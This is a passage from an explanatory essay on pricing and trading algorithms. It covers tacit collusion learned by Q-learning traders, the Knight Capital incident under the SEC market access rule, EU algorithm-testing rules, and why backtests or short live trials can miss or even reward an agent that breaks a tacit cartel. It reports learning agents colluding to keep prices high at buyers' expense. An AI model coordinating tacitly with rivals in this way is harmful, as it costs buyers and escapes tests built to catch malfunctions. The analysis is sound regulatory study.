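Dou and colleagues found that this could happen in two ways. Sometimes the traders learned to respond to suspicious price movements by trading aggressively, much as Green and Porter's firms respond to a low price by producing more. In other markets, no threat was involved. If an aggressive trade lost money through bad luck, the algorithm lowered its estimate of that action's value and stopped trying it, so the estimate was never corrected. All the traders shared this bias and became too cautious, which Dou and colleagues call "artificial stupidity".

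A more sophisticated algorithm would probably have opposite effects in these two cases. If the restraint comes from biased learning, a trader that evaluates aggressive trading correctly can start doing it and keep the profit, at least until the others relearn. If the restraint comes from a threat, a better algorithm may recognise the threat and keep holding back. These predictions follow from the two mechanisms, not from an experiment that upgraded one trader. They depend on whether the algorithms have really learned to punish, which researchers dispute for Q-learning sellers.

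If the restraint ended, the traders would lose profits, but other investors would trade at prices that better reflected the traders' information.

### Would a test catch a broken arrangement?

Regulators already require financial firms to control the risks of automated trading. In the United States, the SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers to have controls that block erroneous orders and orders above preset financial limits, to review these controls regularly, and to have the chief executive certify them every year. Knight paid $12 million to settle what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

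Knight's limits did not stop the trading. The account where its unwanted positions accumulated had a $2 million limit, but nothing blocked further orders once the total passed it. Another control restricted how far an order's price could be from the market price, but it did not cover the 212 customer orders because they had arrived before the market opened. In the SEC's view, a written procedure for double-checking the installation could have prevented the incident.

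The European Union's Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires an investment firm to test a trading algorithm before deploying or substantially updating it. The firm must check, away from the live market, that the algorithm does not behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading, and that it will keep working under stress. It must also set limits in advance on matters such as the number and size of orders and the number of instruments traded.

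Such tests are good at finding malfunctions. Power Peg would have failed one as soon as it kept trading after filling an order. But an agent that ends a tacit arrangement may pass, because all its orders can be valid, correctly priced and within the limits.

A test on past data could even favour the agent that does the most damage. Suppose the four kettle sellers all charge the monopoly price of 2.05, and one owner tests a new agent on last year's prices. The new agent undercuts the others at 1.61. The rivals' recorded prices don't change in response, so the agent appears to raise daily profit by 77%, from 0.20 to 0.355. In the live market, the rivals would notice, and if they all returned to the competitive price for good, the owner's daily profit would fall to 0.08, 59% less than before the upgrade.

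A cautious owner could start with a live trial on one product, but it would have to last longer than the rivals take to react. If they need 12 days to notice a price cut, a one-week trial will show only the gain from the cut and not the effect of their response.

The owner could also let the new agent play against simulated rivals that respond and learn, and compare every seller's profit before and after the upgrade. But the results would depend on how closely the simulated rivals match the real ones, whose software the owner does not have. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, warn that failures can arise between agents, beyond the reach of any single organisation's controls. An exchange or online marketplace would be better placed to run a joint test. Competing sellers who shared their pricing software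 to organise one themselves would risk turning a tacit arrangement into an explicit one.

Even a perfect test would not settle which result should count as a failure. Rules against disorderly trading treat sudden price movements as a warning sign, so a successful cartel, which keeps prices steady, raises no alarm. An upgrade that breaks the cartel may raise one by causing a sharp fall in prices, even though that fall benefits every buyer.
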